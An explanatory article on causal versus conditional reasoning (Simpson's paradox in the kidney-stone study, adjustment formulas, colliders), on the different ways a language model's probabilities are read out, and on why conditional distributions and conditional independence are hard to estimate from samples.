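# How reliably language models reason about cause and probability, and why conditional distributions are hard to recover from samples

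## Conditional probability, causal effects and what counts as a model's probability

A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). A sampling program picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Chatbots and AI agents run on this loop. Their users often want conditional probabilities, such as the probability of a disease given a positive test, or of a loan default given a missed payment. Causal questions are about what would happen if somebody acted, such as whether a drug would help or a price cut would increase profit.

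Researchers have been measuring how well language models answer conditional and causal questions. Interpreting their results requires some definitions, because the two kinds of question can have opposite answers even when they are about the same records. A single model can also yield several different numbers that people call "its probability".

### Seven hundred kidney patients

Charig, Webb and colleagues (1986), in *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi*, compared ways of removing kidney stones. They counted a treatment as a success if, after three months, the stones had gone or had shrunk below 2 mm. Open surgery, treatment A from here on, succeeded in 273 of 350 patients. Percutaneous nephrolithotomy, a keyhole operation and here treatment B, succeeded in 289 of 350. (Shockwave treatment beat both at 92%, so nobody should take medical advice from what follows.) Bottou, Peters and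 colleagues (2012), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, reproduce the split by stone size from the study's own tables:

| | Small stones | Large stones | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 81 of 87 (93%) | 192 of 263 (73%) | 273 of 350 (78%) |
| Treatment B | 234 of 270 (87%) | 55 of 80 (69%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |
| Both | 315 of 357 (88%) | 247 of 343 (72%) | 562 of 700 (80%) |

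Each patient has a stone size S, a treatment T and a result R. The joint distribution gives the probability of each of the eight combinations of their values. For example, the chance that a patient drawn at random from the 700 had a small stone, treatment A and a success is 81/700, about 12%. Summing the joint distribution over the variables a question doesn't involve gives a marginal distribution. Summing over T and R shows that 357 of the 700 patients had small stones, so P(S = small) is 51%.

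A conditional distribution comes from filtering. Gutmann (2025), in *Actions and their Effects*, describes the procedure: keep the cases that match the observation, drop the rest and rescale so that the probabilities again sum to 1. Keep only the patients who had treatment A, and P(R = success | T = A) is 273/350, or 78%. Add stone size to the filter and P(R = success | T = A, S = small) is 81/87, or 93%. Swapping the two sides of the bar changes the question. Treatment succeeded for 88% of the patients with small stones, but only 56% of the successes were small-stone cases. Bayes' rule links the two directions:

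P(X = x | Y = y) = P(Y = y | X = x) × P(X = x) / P(Y = y)

P(X = x) is the prior, the probability before the evidence Y = y comes in, and the left-hand side is the posterior.

### Why the ranking flips

Treatment A did better on small stones, and it did better on large stones. Treatment B did better overall. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox, after Edward Simpson, who described it in 1951. Nobody has made an arithmetic mistake. An overall rate is a weighted average of the rates in the subgroups, and the two treatments have very different weights:

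A: 0.931 × 0.249 + 0.730 × 0.751 = 0.780

B: 0.867 × 0.771 + 0.688 × 0.229 = 0.826

Three quarters of the A patients had large stones, against fewer than a quarter of the B patients, because doctors knew the stone size and sent the easier cases to the gentler operation. Stone size also affected success more than the choice of operation did. *Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither* puts the gap in success between small and large stones at 16 points (88% against 72%) and the gap between treatments at 5. If stone size had a smaller effect, the uneven assignment could not have reversed the ranking of the treatments.

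The 83% success rate for treatment B is still the right estimate if all we know about a patient in these files is that they had treatment B. But a surgeon choosing a treatment needs to know how it would affect the chance of success.

### From seeing to doing

That number comes from an interventional distribution, which Judea Pearl writes as P(R | do(T = A)). It gives the probability of each result if somebody set the treatment to A for everyone. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016) explain in *The Effects of Interventions* that conditioning only narrows attention to some of the cases, whereas intervening changes the system that produces them.

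To work out what the changed system would do, one needs a description of how it works. A structural causal model supplies one, as a set of equations that say how each variable arises from its causes and from chance. For the kidney data:

S = f(U₁)

T = g(S, U₂)

R = h(T, S, U₃)

The U terms stand for everything the model leaves out and are assumed to be independent of one another. The model's graph has arrows from S to T, from S to R and from T to R. Stone size is a confounder, a common cause of treatment and result. Intervening to set T to A means replacing the equation for T with T = A. This removes the arrow from S to T and leaves the other two equations unchanged.

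The adjustment formula follows in a few lines. Before the intervention, the joint distribution factorises as P(S) × P(T | S) × P(R | T, S). The intervention strikes out the middle factor, because the doctors no longer choose. The share of patients with large stones does not change, and neither does the way stones of a given size respond to a given operation. Summing over stone size gives

P(R = r | do(T = t)) = Σ_s P(R = r | T = t, S = s) × P(S = s)

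The right-hand side contains only quantities that anyone can compute from the table:

A: 0.931 × 0.510 + 0.730 × 0.490 = 0.833

B: 0.867 × 0.510 + 0.688 × 0.490 = 0.779

So treatment A would succeed in about 83% of patients and treatment B in about 78%, almost exactly the raw rates with the labels exchanged. The subgroup rates are the same ones as before. Only the weights have moved, from each treatment's own mix of patients to the mix in the whole group. (Pearl, Glymour and Jewell retell the same counts as a story about a drug and gender. Working from rounded percentages, they get 0.832 and 0.782.)

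An equivalent method, called inverse probability weighting, reweights patients instead of rates. Only 87 of the 357 small-stone patients had treatment A, so each of them stands in for about 4.1 small-stone patients. Each of the 263 large-stone patients who had A stands in for about 1.3 large-stone patients. Counting successes with these weights again gives A a success rate of 83%. The weights also make a practical weakness easy to see. If doctors had given treatment A to only two patients with small stones, half of the estimate would have depended on those two.

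### What licenses the adjustment

The formula gives the causal effect only under an assumption about the graph, which Pearl calls the back-door criterion. A set of variables Z meets this criterion for the effect of X on Y if no variable in Z is a direct or indirect effect of X, and if Z blocks every path between X and Y that starts with an arrow into X. Such paths carry correlation but none of X's influence on Y. In the kidney case, the assumption is that the operation did not alter the recorded stone size, and that nothing besides stone size influenced both the doctors' choice and the result.

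We can safely assume that the operation did not change the recorded size. It is much less certain that no other factor influenced both the choice of operation and its outcome. Bottou's web post *Confounding* (2018) gives the example of whether an experienced surgeon was available, which could have influenced the choice and surely affects the outcome. Splitting the table by surgeon might flip the ranking back, but we can't tell from the table, or from more records of the same three variables. Pearl (2018) points out in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* that the assumptions in a graph of this shape have no testable consequences, so the estimate relies entirely on them. Random assignment avoids this problem because if a coin flip decides who gets which operation, nothing about the patient or surgeon can influence the choice, and P(R |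 T) equals P(R | do(T)) without any adjustment.

Splitting the data by every available variable can mislead, because some variables come after the treatment. Suppose the counts in the table stay the same, but "small" and "large" become low and high blood pressure measured after the operation. If the treatment acts partly by changing blood pressure, and nothing influenced who got which treatment, then the pooled rates reflect the causal effects and treatment B is better. The same 700 records therefore support opposite decisions depending on whether the column variable was measured before or after treatment, which the counts don't show.

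Adjusting for a collider does worse damage. A collider is a common effect of two variables, and looking only at cases with one value of it can make its causes correlate. An invented trial randomly assigns 100 patients to open surgery and 100 to keyhole surgery, and both operations succeed 80% of the time. Every patient whose operation failed comes back to the clinic in pain. So do half of the successful open-surgery patients, because the wound hurts, and an eighth of the successful keyhole patients. Coming back is therefore a common effect of the operation and its result. Among the patients who came back, open surgery succeeded in 40 of 60 and keyhole surgery in 10 of 30. Among those who stayed away, both succeeded every time. Replacing stone size with "came back" in the adjustment formula gives success rates of 85% for open surgery and 70% for keyhole surgery, a 15-point difference between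 two equally effective operations.

A purely statistical definition of confounding does not protect against this. Charig's 1995 letter, *Confounding and Simpson's paradox*, quotes Steven Julious and Mark Mullee's definition, under which confounding occurs when exposure and outcome are both "strongly associated with a third variable". Returning to the clinic fits this definition as well as stone size does, and the two differ in the direction of their arrows in the causal graph. The rule "never adjust for a collider" is also unsafe. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell give a graph in which one variable is both a collider and a confounder, and the analyst must adjust for it together with one of its neighbours.

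### Seeing, doing, imagining

Pearl sorts questions like these into a hierarchy of three levels. Association, or seeing, covers conditional probabilities, P(y | x), such as the probability that treatment worked given that the patient had treatment B. Intervention, or doing, covers P(y | do(x)), such as the probability that treatment would work if we gave everybody treatment B. Counterfactuals, or imagining, concern what would have happened in a given case had something been different, such as whether treatment A would have worked for a patient with a large stone whose treatment B failed.

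B's failure gives us information about this patient, so we can't simply use A's 73% success rate on large stones. If a single hidden trait, such as the hardness of the stone, determines both outcomes, then A works for every patient B works for, plus another 4.3% of all patients with large stones. That is 14% of the 31.3% whom B fails. If A instead works for every patient whom B fails, the answer is 100%. Both possibilities fit the observed success rates, and even a perfect randomised trial could not distinguish them, because the same untreated stone cannot be given both treatments independently. A full structural causal model would settle the question, because its equations also specify what happens to each individual when one input changes.

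A model that can answer counterfactual questions can also answer interventional and associational ones, but the reverse is not true. Pearl holds that data from a lower level are not enough to answer a higher-level question without added assumptions, and later work turned this claim into a theorem.

### Three numbers that pass for a model's probability

Even with the right answer defined this way, we still need to determine the language model's answer. Suppose someone describes a patient to a model and asks whether treatment A will work.

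One way to get a probability from a model is to ask it a YES or NO question and read its next-token probabilities for those two words before sampling. *Scored vs. Generated Readouts in Behavioral Language Models* (2026) uses this method and divides the probability of YES by the total for YES and NO. A model that puts 0.6 on YES, 0.2 on NO and the rest on other tokens therefore scores 0.75.

Another way is to ask for a stated probability, a number that the model writes in its reply. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) gives the model a short situation and a statement, asks how likely the statement is to be true "using common sense", and requires a final line with a percentage. A variant asks for five estimates, each with a weight. Researchers can also ask for a whole distribution, such as the share of people who would choose each option in a survey.

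The remaining method is to ask the same question many times in separate conversations and count the answers, which gives a sampled frequency. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, used 1,024 separate calls per test. With only 100 calls, an estimate of a true rate of 78% would have a standard error of about four points, too large to distinguish the two kidney treatments reliably. With 1,024 calls, the standard error is about 1.3 points.

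The next-token probability and the sampled frequency have to agree only when the answer is one token long, the model gives it immediately, and the program samples from the unmodified probabilities. In practice, one of these conditions usually fails. Most systems apply a setting called temperature, which sharpens or flattens the probabilities before sampling. At temperature 0, the program always picks the most likely token, so a model that gives YES a probability of 0.6 answers YES every time.

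Tokens also correspond poorly to events in the world. The actions "move left" and "move right" begin with the same token, as Gu and colleagues point out, and a three-letter airport code can take several tokens. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* that many different strings can express one answer, which splits its probability among them. Multiplying token probabilities gives the probability of a whole sentence, but *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (2025) notes that longer sentences score lower and that paraphrasing a sentence or dividing it into different tokens changes the result. The probability that sentence B follows sentence A in text may also differ from the probability of event B given event A. Some companies don't expose their models' token probabilities, so only stated and sampled probabilities are available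 for those models.

Nothing in how a model generates text makes its stated probability match either of the others. A model can give each token of "50%" a probability close to 1. Hu and colleagues describe models that are told a coin lands heads with probability 0.7, repeat the figure correctly when asked, and then assign "heads" and "tails" probabilities quite different from 0.7 and 0.3 when asked to flip it. In *Certain but not Probable?* (2025), GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat both answered "heads" to every coin flip and "4" to every die roll, in five samples from each of two prompt versions. A fair coin lands heads ten times in a row about once in a thousand tries.

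The gap between a model's repeated answers and the distribution it states can be just as wide for questions that don't involve dice. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) tested Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, on the destinations of travellers leaving Indianapolis airport. The model named two different airports across 300 requests for one destination, but listed 35 when asked once for the full distribution.

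This does not necessarily make the model wrong 300 times, because "Name one destination" may reasonably be read as a request for a best guess, and a best guess should not vary. The repeated answers are then a fair record of the model's top choice but a very poor estimate of how travellers are distributed across destinations. The stated distribution seems better for that estimate. *BehaviorBench* (2026) found that stated distributions tend to be closer to human data than distributions built from repeated answers. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) used stated distributions for a similar reason, citing earlier evidence that token probabilities concentrate on a few answers far more than human opinion does. But an agent that has to act unpredictably, such as one assigning patients to treatments at random, acts on its samples, so being able to describe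 the odds accurately does not help it.

### Reasoning and code

Many current models have a reasoning mode, a setting in which they write out intermediate steps before they answer. It changes what a next-token probability means. Write r for one particular chain of reasoning. Then

P(answer) = Σ_r P(r) × P(answer | r)

Token probabilities read after the reasoning give P(answer | r), where r is the particular chain the model wrote. A model might adjust for stone size in 60% of its chains and compare raw rates in the other 40%. At the end of each chain it may put 99% probability on its answer, which is A in the chains that adjust and B in the rest. The split shows up only in the frequency of answers across many samples, which is close to 60% for A. Gu and colleagues avoided reading probabilities after long reasoning because the reasoning may already have settled the answer. *Scored vs. Generated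 Readouts in Behavioral Language Models* studies this difference by measuring the YES probability once directly and once after the model has written two to four sentences of rationale, with the rest of the set-up held fixed.

With code execution, a model writes a program, runs it and uses the output. For the kidney table, this takes care of the arithmetic, but the model still has to choose the formula, and the program will run without error even if that formula averages over a collider instead of a confounder. Code also nearly solves the problem of biased coin flips. When Gu and colleagues let Gemini models write Python to draw random numbers, the programs called a proper random number generator but set no seed, the starting value that determines its output. Separate runs then produced the same draws, probably because the environment fixed the seed. Telling the models to seed from the clock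 solved this for Gemini 3.0 Pro, but Gemini 2.5 did not always follow the instruction.

### Measuring how far apart two distributions are

Comparing a model's distribution P with a target distribution Q calls for a single number. Total variation distance is the easier one to read:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ_y |P(y) − Q(y)|

Total variation distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap, and it equals the amount of probability one would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Gu and colleagues asked models for a random digit from 0 to 9, without reasoning, and recorded the next-token probabilities. OLMo 3 7B Think, a small open reasoning model, put 69% on the digit 3, and its distance from the uniform target works out at 0.65. The base model, which was trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant, put no more than 14% on any digit, and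 its distance was 0.11.

KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler, weighs the ratios between probabilities instead of the differences:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ_y P(y) × ln(P(y) / Q(y))

KL divergence is 0 for identical distributions and has no upper limit. For the same digits, it is about 1.29 for the reasoning model and 0.04 for the base model. Unlike total variation distance, it depends on the order of its arguments. If P is a model that always answers "heads" and Q is a fair coin, the total variation distance is 0.5 in either order. KL(P ‖ Q) is ln 2, about 0.69, but KL(Q ‖ P) is infinite because P gives no probability to tails, which has probability 0.5 under Q.

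## Why conditional distributions are hard to estimate from samples

Filtering cases to get a conditional distribution leaves less data to estimate from. Only 80 of the 700 kidney patients had both a large stone and treatment B, so the 69% success rate in that group has a standard error of about 5 points. If the patients were split further by sex, the surgeon's experience and a few other conditions, most groups would contain a handful of people or nobody. To estimate anything for an empty group, an analyst has to use data from other groups, so the estimate depends on an assumption about which groups are alike.

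### Counting cells

With 1,000 samples of a yes/no outcome whose true probability is 0.3, the standard error of the estimated probability is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 1000), or about 0.014. Five yes/no conditions split the same samples into 32 cells, with an average of about 31 samples per cell. In a cell of that size with the same true probability, the standard error is about 0.08, so an estimate of 0.2 or 0.4 would not be unusual.

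Ten yes/no conditions make 1,024 cells, with an average of about one sample per cell. If all cells are equally likely, about 385 of them will be empty by chance. Getting the error back down to 0.015 in every cell would take about a million samples, and more in practice, because real cases are concentrated in a few cells.

In *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) use this arithmetic to construct intervals for a condition with K possible values and an outcome with known limits. The intervals contain the true conditional average with a chosen probability, whatever the distribution. With n samples in total, their average width shrinks at least as fast as √(K/n). For an outcome between 0 and 1, a cell with 31 samples gets a 90% interval of ±0.22, while an empty cell gets the whole range from 0 to 1, which is valid but uninformative.

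### Borrowing from similar cases

If a condition is continuous, such as a patient's exact weight, every case has its own value and counting cells is hopeless from the start. The usual remedy is to average over nearby cases. Suppose the success rate changes gradually, so that moving a distance h changes it by at most a constant times h. With d conditions, a box of side h contains roughly n × h^d of the n samples. Averaging over the box brings in an error of order h, because cases at its edge differ from the one at the centre, and a sampling error of order 1/√(n h^d). Widening the box makes the mismatch worse and the noise better. The total is about as small as it can get when the two are equal:

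h ≈ 1/√(n h^d), which gives h ≈ n^(−1/(2+d))

The statistician Charles Stone proved in the early 1980s that no method can beat this rate across all functions of this kind. The error falls as n^(−1/3) with one condition and as n^(−1/12) with ten, so halving it takes 8 times the data in the first case and 4,096 times in the second. Ignoring constants, 1,000 samples with one condition give the same error as a trillion samples with ten. Smoother functions are easier to estimate. If β is roughly the number of times one can differentiate the function, the error with d conditions falls as n^(−β/(2β + d)), so a function of ten conditions with β = 10 has the same n^(−1/3) rate as the one-condition case above.

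All of this relies on the rate changing gradually, which no finite sample can confirm. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that if the condition is continuous, an interval that is valid for every distribution can't shrink to zero width. For a yes/no outcome with a probability of 0.3 everywhere, a 90% interval has to be at least 0.38 wide on average, however many samples there are.

Their proof rests on a neat trick. Draw a billion patients from the population, write down each one's exact measurements and outcome, and treat that list as a population of its own. On the list, every combination of measurements belongs to a single patient with a fixed outcome, so the success rate given the measurements is always 0 or 1. A sample of 1,000 from the list will almost certainly contain no patient twice. It therefore looks just like a sample from the original population, in which everybody's chance was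 0.3. An interval that is valid for both populations has to allow for both answers. (A refined version of the argument yields the figure of 0.38.)

One option is to estimate an average over a group, such as the success rate for patients who weigh 70 to 75 kg. The guarantee then holds again, and the intervals shrink with more data. But the group average may not match the success rate for any individual patient in the group.

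### One outcome per context

The billion-patient list is an extreme version of an everyday problem. Suppose half of a shop's customers buy something on 20% of their visits and the other half on 80%, and nothing on record shows who is who. At another shop the rates are 40% and 60%, and at a third everybody buys half the time. If each visit is independent, the three shops compare as follows:

| Buying rates of the two halves | Buy on a single visit | Buy on both of two visits | Buy on one of two | Buy on neither |
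|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.8 | 50% | 34% | 32% | 34% |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 50% | 26% | 48% | 26% |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |

A few hundred customers are enough to tell the 0.2/0.8 shop from the 0.4/0.6 shop if there are two visits per customer, but no number of customers is enough if there is only one visit from each.

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, built a training method on this fact. They train a model on pairs of independent responses to the same input, then compare the probability it gives to a response y on its own with the probability it gives to y after seeing y as the other member of the pair. If the model already has the right probability for that input, the extra response should change nothing. They prove that, for a model with calibrated predictions of pairs, the quantity

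P(y) × (P(second is y | first is y) − P(y))

is the variance of the true probability around the model's prediction. For the 0.2/0.8 shop it comes to 0.5 × (0.68 − 0.5) = 0.09, a standard deviation of 0.3, which is exactly how far each customer's rate lies from 0.5. For the 0.4/0.6 shop it is 0.01, a standard deviation of 0.1.

A second outcome drawn for the same input has no easy substitute. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) points out that copying each outcome to make a fake pair fails because the copies always agree. Another common approach is to train several models and treat their disagreement as a measure of what they have not learned. Johnson and colleagues tried this on a function with fine wiggles, and the models converged on the same wrong curve with high confidence.

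Two draws also reveal only the spread of the rates. Imagine a fourth shop where 18% of customers always buy, 18% never do and the rest buy half the time. Its purchase patterns match those of the 0.2/0.8 shop over two or three visits. They differ only at four visits, when 22% of its customers buy every time, compared with 20.6% at the 0.2/0.8 shop. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) finds that the data required to recover such detail grow with the number of possible answers raised to the power of the number of draws. This requirement is manageable for yes/no answers but extremely large for free text.

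Language models mostly have to estimate from contexts that appear only once in their training data. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 sequences of ten tokens, while training sets contain roughly 10^13 tokens. Nearly all of those sequences are gibberish, and some long passages, such as software licences and famous speeches, recur. But a paragraph from an ordinary email will usually occur once, with one continuation. To estimate what else could have followed, the model has to pool that paragraph with other contexts, and its architecture and training determine which ones. This pooling plays the same role as the smoothness assumption in the box example, but here the assumption is implicit.

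Pooling groups with different success rates can give a probability that is correct on average but wrong for each group. A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A model that gives every treatment-A patient in the kidney study a 78% chance of success is perfectly calibrated on those patients, although the rate was 93% for small stones and 73% for large ones. In free text, a low probability can also be ambiguous. Johnson and colleagues consider a user asking a model about digit 5641 of π. A low probability for the reply "That is 7" could mean that the model hasn't learned the digit, or only that a correct reply can be phrased in many other ways.

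When contexts repeat, a model can learn to distinguish questions with a fixed answer from questions whose answer is random. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (2024) describes a language model trained on made-up questions with one-bit answers. Some questions had a fixed answer, drawn once at random, and the others got a new random answer each time they appeared. When the prompt supplied an answer, the model adopted it if the question had a fixed answer, even if the supplied one was wrong, and ignored it if the question had a random answer. However, each question included a bit that marked its type, and ordinary text has no such label.

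### Does X still matter once Z is known?

One could ask only whether a variable still matters once another is known, rather than estimate a whole conditional distribution. In the kidney data, for example, one could ask whether the choice of operation makes any difference among patients with the same stone size. If X carries no further information about Y once Z is known, X and Y are conditionally independent given Z, or in symbols p(x, y | z) = p(x | z) × p(y | z). He, Pogodin and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* that almost any scientific hypothesis that "controls for" a confounder needs a test of this kind. So do standard algorithms that infer causal graphs from data.

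Testing for dependence is easy without conditioning on Z. A permutation test shuffles the X values across cases many times, recomputes the correlation each time, and reports a dependence if the real correlation exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones. The test raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time for any distribution, and with enough data a well-chosen version will detect any real dependence.

*The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2019) proves a limit on tests of whether two variables are independent given a continuous variable Z. If a test keeps its false-alarm rate at or below α for every conditionally independent distribution with a density, then its chance of detecting a dependence is also at most α for every dependent distribution with a density, whatever the sample size. Without further assumptions, a test that guarantees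 a 5% false-alarm rate is therefore no better at detecting dependence than ignoring the data and reporting dependence at random 5% of the time.

The proof starts from any distribution in which X and Y are dependent given Z, and hides X in the far decimals of Z. For example, if Z is a body temperature of 37.214 and X is a dose of 58, the temperature becomes 37.21400000058. Once every patient's temperature is altered this way, the dose can be read from the temperature, so it adds nothing about Y once the temperature is known, and X and Y are conditionally independent given Z. Because the data have changed only far down the decimals, a test that reports a dependence in the original data will nearly always report one in the altered data too, where it is a false alarm. Since the test may raise false alarms with probability at most α, it can detect the original dependence with probability at most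 about α. Shah and Peters use binary digits and add a little noise so that the altered variables have a density. To handle tests that are sensitive to tiny changes, they consider many ways of hiding X in Z and show that, with at least one of them, the test still reports a dependence.

The theorem requires only Z to be continuous, so it covers yes/no treatments and outcomes. It still applies when all the variables are restricted to a bounded range. Shah and Peters exhibit a dependent distribution whose total variation distance from every conditionally independent one is at least 1/24, so the difficulty doesn't come from dependent distributions lying arbitrarily close to independent ones. A test that checks the tenth decimal of the temperature would detect a dose hidden there but miss one hidden at the twentieth, and for every test there is some place to hide the dose where the test would miss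 it.

Most tests used in practice have the weaker guarantee that, for each fixed distribution, the false-alarm rate eventually settles at or below α, with no sample size that works for all distributions. Two earlier papers proposed tests with this guarantee that would also detect any dependence given enough data, but their proofs had gaps. Sutherland (2026), in *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable*, proved that no such test exists. Every test with the weaker guarantee has a long-run detection rate barely above α for some dependent distributions.

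The weaker promise does buy something, though. Sutherland constructs a test from a measure of dependence Δ, which runs from 0 to 1, and a threshold δ that the analyst picks. Its detection rate tends to

α + (1 − α) × min(1, Δ/δ)

With α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the test eventually detects any dependence with Δ of 0.1 or more, and one with Δ = 0.02 about 24% of the time. But it provides no sample size that guarantees these detection rates. Lowering the threshold as data accumulate would eventually catch every dependence, but the false-alarm rate would keep returning to nearly 100% for some independent distribution.

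### Assumptions that make testing possible

If Z takes only a limited number of values, one can shuffle X among the cases that share a value, and the guarantees return. Canonne, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2018) show in *Testing Conditional Independence of Discrete Distributions* that when X and Y are yes/no variables, testing for a dependence of fixed strength takes on the order of n^(6/7) samples, where n is the number of Z values and is large. This is fewer samples than there are cells. Their test combines evidence from all the cells with at least four samples, so it can detect dependence even when those cells have too few samples to be estimated separately. It needs four because p₀₀p₁₁ − p₀₁p₁₀ is zero within a cell if X and Y are independent, and an unbiased estimate of its square, which multiplies four probabilities together, takes four samples. In the earlier example of 1,000 samples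 in 1,024 cells, only about 18 cells would have four or more. With 4,000 samples, more than half would.

For continuous Z, the main alternative is to assume that the conditional distributions change gradually as Z changes. In *Minimax Optimal Conditional Independence Testing*, Neykov, Balakrishnan and Wasserman (2020) make such an assumption and divide Z into bins. With one continuous condition and discrete X and Y, the weakest dependence that a test can reliably detect, measured as total variation distance from independence, shrinks as n^(−2/5), so detecting a dependence a quarter as strong takes 32 times as much data. They prove that no test can beat this rate, which is slightly faster than Stone's n^(−1/3) for estimating a function of one condition.

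In *Local permutation tests for conditional independence*, Chen, Hore and Barber (2026) use the data to set the bins, which can be as small as two patients. The test sorts the patients by weight, pairs each with a neighbour, and swaps the treatments within randomly chosen pairs to see what the results would look like if treatment didn't matter. Two patients of almost the same weight stand in for two draws from a single patient, which aren't available. Chen and colleagues show that using pairs reduces power by at most a constant if the conditional distributions are smooth. The false-alarm rate is only approximately right, and the approximation gets worse the more the treatment distribution differs between neighbours. *Testing conditional independence under isotonicity* (2025) assumes, instead of smoothness, that X tends to rise as Z rises.

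If P(X | Z) is already known, one can instead draw new X values from it and check whether the real values are more strongly related to Y than the new ones are. This controls false alarms at any sample size and needs no assumption about Y. In a randomised trial, P(X | Z) is known because the experimenter set the assignment probabilities.

Shah and Peters propose their own test, which uses any regression method to predict X from Z and Y from Z, then checks whether the two sets of prediction errors are correlated. The false-alarm rate is correct if the product of the two regressions' mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n. Each regression can therefore be fairly poor, but with d conditions, at least one of the functions being estimated must generally have a smoothness β of at least d/2, which means about five derivatives for ten conditions. The test can also miss a real dependence. For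 example, if a drug helps light patients and harms heavy ones to the same degree, the correlations cancel.

### Choosing the condition

So far, we have assumed no control over which conditions the samples meet. Estimation is easier when we can choose a condition and request samples that meet it. For example, a shop that can invite the same customer back can observe a second visit, and a researcher with an empty cell in a table can collect samples to fill it.

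The effect is largest in sequences. A hidden Markov model is a simple sequence generator with an unseen state that changes at random from step to step. Each state emits a visible symbol with certain probabilities. *Learning Hidden Markov Models Using Conditional Samples* (Kakade, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2024) studies how to recover such a model from its output. Computer scientists believe that no efficient method can do this in general from ordinary samples, because these models can encode parity with noise, a notoriously hard problem.

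In the puzzle, each sample is a string of, say, 100 random bits followed by a label. The label records whether the number of ones at certain secret positions is odd, but it is flipped 10% of the time. A few hundred samples contain enough information to identify the secret positions. Finding them is hard because every other combination of bits, including any single bit, is uncorrelated with the label, which leaves 2^100 candidates to search through.

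A learner that can choose the bits and request labels can test each position separately. When it sets one bit to 1 and the rest to 0, the label is usually 1 if that position is in the secret set and 0 if it isn't. If the learner requests 15 labels for each of the 100 positions, 1,500 in all, and takes the majority label at each position, it recovers the whole set with a probability above 99%. A passive learner would need about 2^100 samples to see any particular one of those strings.

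Kakade and colleagues extended this idea to hidden Markov models that meet a technical condition they call high fidelity, and left the general case open. Liu and Moitra (2024), in *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model*, solved the general case with an algorithm that learns any distribution of low rank. A distribution has rank S if the probabilities of all possible continuations after any beginning are a weighted combination of those after S reference beginnings. Hidden Markov models with S states have rank at most S. The number of requests the algorithm needs grows only polynomially with S, the number of symbols, the length of the sequence and the accuracy required. The algorithm finds suitable reference beginnings, learns how to express other beginnings in terms of them, and then generates text one symbol at a time. Small errors would normally multiply as it generates, so it corrects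 the estimate at every step by moving it to the closest valid distribution, as measured by KL divergence.

The easiest target for such requests is another language model, which will continue any prompt as many times as someone pays for. New continuations can't be requested from a fixed collection of web pages, so for human text Kakade and colleagues point to annotators who complete prompts.

Sampling under a chosen condition is still observation rather than intervention. Every additional record of a patient who had treatment A describes someone for whom doctors chose A, so the ranking in the kidney table would remain misleading however many such records were collected.

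### Worst cases and natural data

Shah and Peters prove that every test of conditional independence has a distribution that defeats it. Their construction hides the dependence in distant decimal places of a measurement. Hospital data are unlikely to contain such distributions, since thermometers don't record ten decimals, and those decimals wouldn't encode a patient's dose if they did. Popular tests still fail often in practice, and He and colleagues argue that the hiding construction doesn't explain why. They trace the false positives to a more ordinary cause.

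The tests have to estimate how X and Y each depend on Z, and the errors in the two estimates can be correlated. Suppose dose and recovery time both rise steeply with weight among the heaviest patients, and an analyst fits straight lines. Both lines will be too low for those patients, so the leftover errors will be correlated even if dose has no effect on recovery. More data makes this worse, because the spurious correlation stays the same size while the test becomes more sensitive. He et al. prove that if the true conditional averages were available, it would be easy to build a valid test that detects any fixed dependence given enough data. They also find that tuning a test to detect dependence at particular values of Z increases its power but also tends to raise its false-alarm rate.

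Stone's rate is also a worst case, because it describes the hardest function of ten conditions, one that varies with all ten. If only two of the ten matter, and the analyst or the model can identify which two, the problem is about as hard as one with two conditions.

Similarity in wording is a poor guide to which samples from different contexts to pool. Changing "positive" to "negative" in a medical note should change the prediction completely, while adding a page about the patient's holiday plans should change almost nothing. A model that has learned which differences matter faces a much easier problem than the length of its prompts would suggest. Comparing its probabilities with data on real populations is one way to test how well it has learned this.

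## What predicting text does and does not teach about conditionals and causes

A language model that had fitted unlimited text perfectly would have no sampling error, but it would have exact values for only some conditional probabilities. It would need a great deal of arithmetic to calculate others from those, and it could not derive causal effects without further assumptions.

### Later text given earlier text

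By the chain rule, the probability of any sequence is a product of conditional probabilities:

P(x₁, x₂, …, x_L) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_L | x₁, …, x_{L−1})

A next-token model supplies these factors one at a time. In training, it assigns a probability q(x | c) to every token x that could follow the text so far, c. Its penalty is −ln q for the token that actually came next. If x follows c with frequency P(x | c), the average penalty after c is

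Σ_x P(x | c) × (−ln q(x | c)) = H(c) + KL(P(· | c) ‖ q(· | c))

The entropy H(c) measures how unpredictable the next token is, and the model can't change it. The KL divergence is zero only if q equals P. Training therefore pushes the model towards the true frequency of each next token given everything before it.

Imagine that a hospital writes one line per kidney patient, always in the order stone size, treatment, result. A model that fits these lines perfectly has P(S), P(T | S) and P(R | S, T). None of its predictions gives the share of small stones among the successes. To get that, one has to add up every way a line could end in success:

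P(S = small | R = success) = Σ_t P(small) P(t | small) P(success | small, t) / Σ_s Σ_t P(s) P(t | s) P(success | s, t) = 0.450 / 0.803 = 0.56

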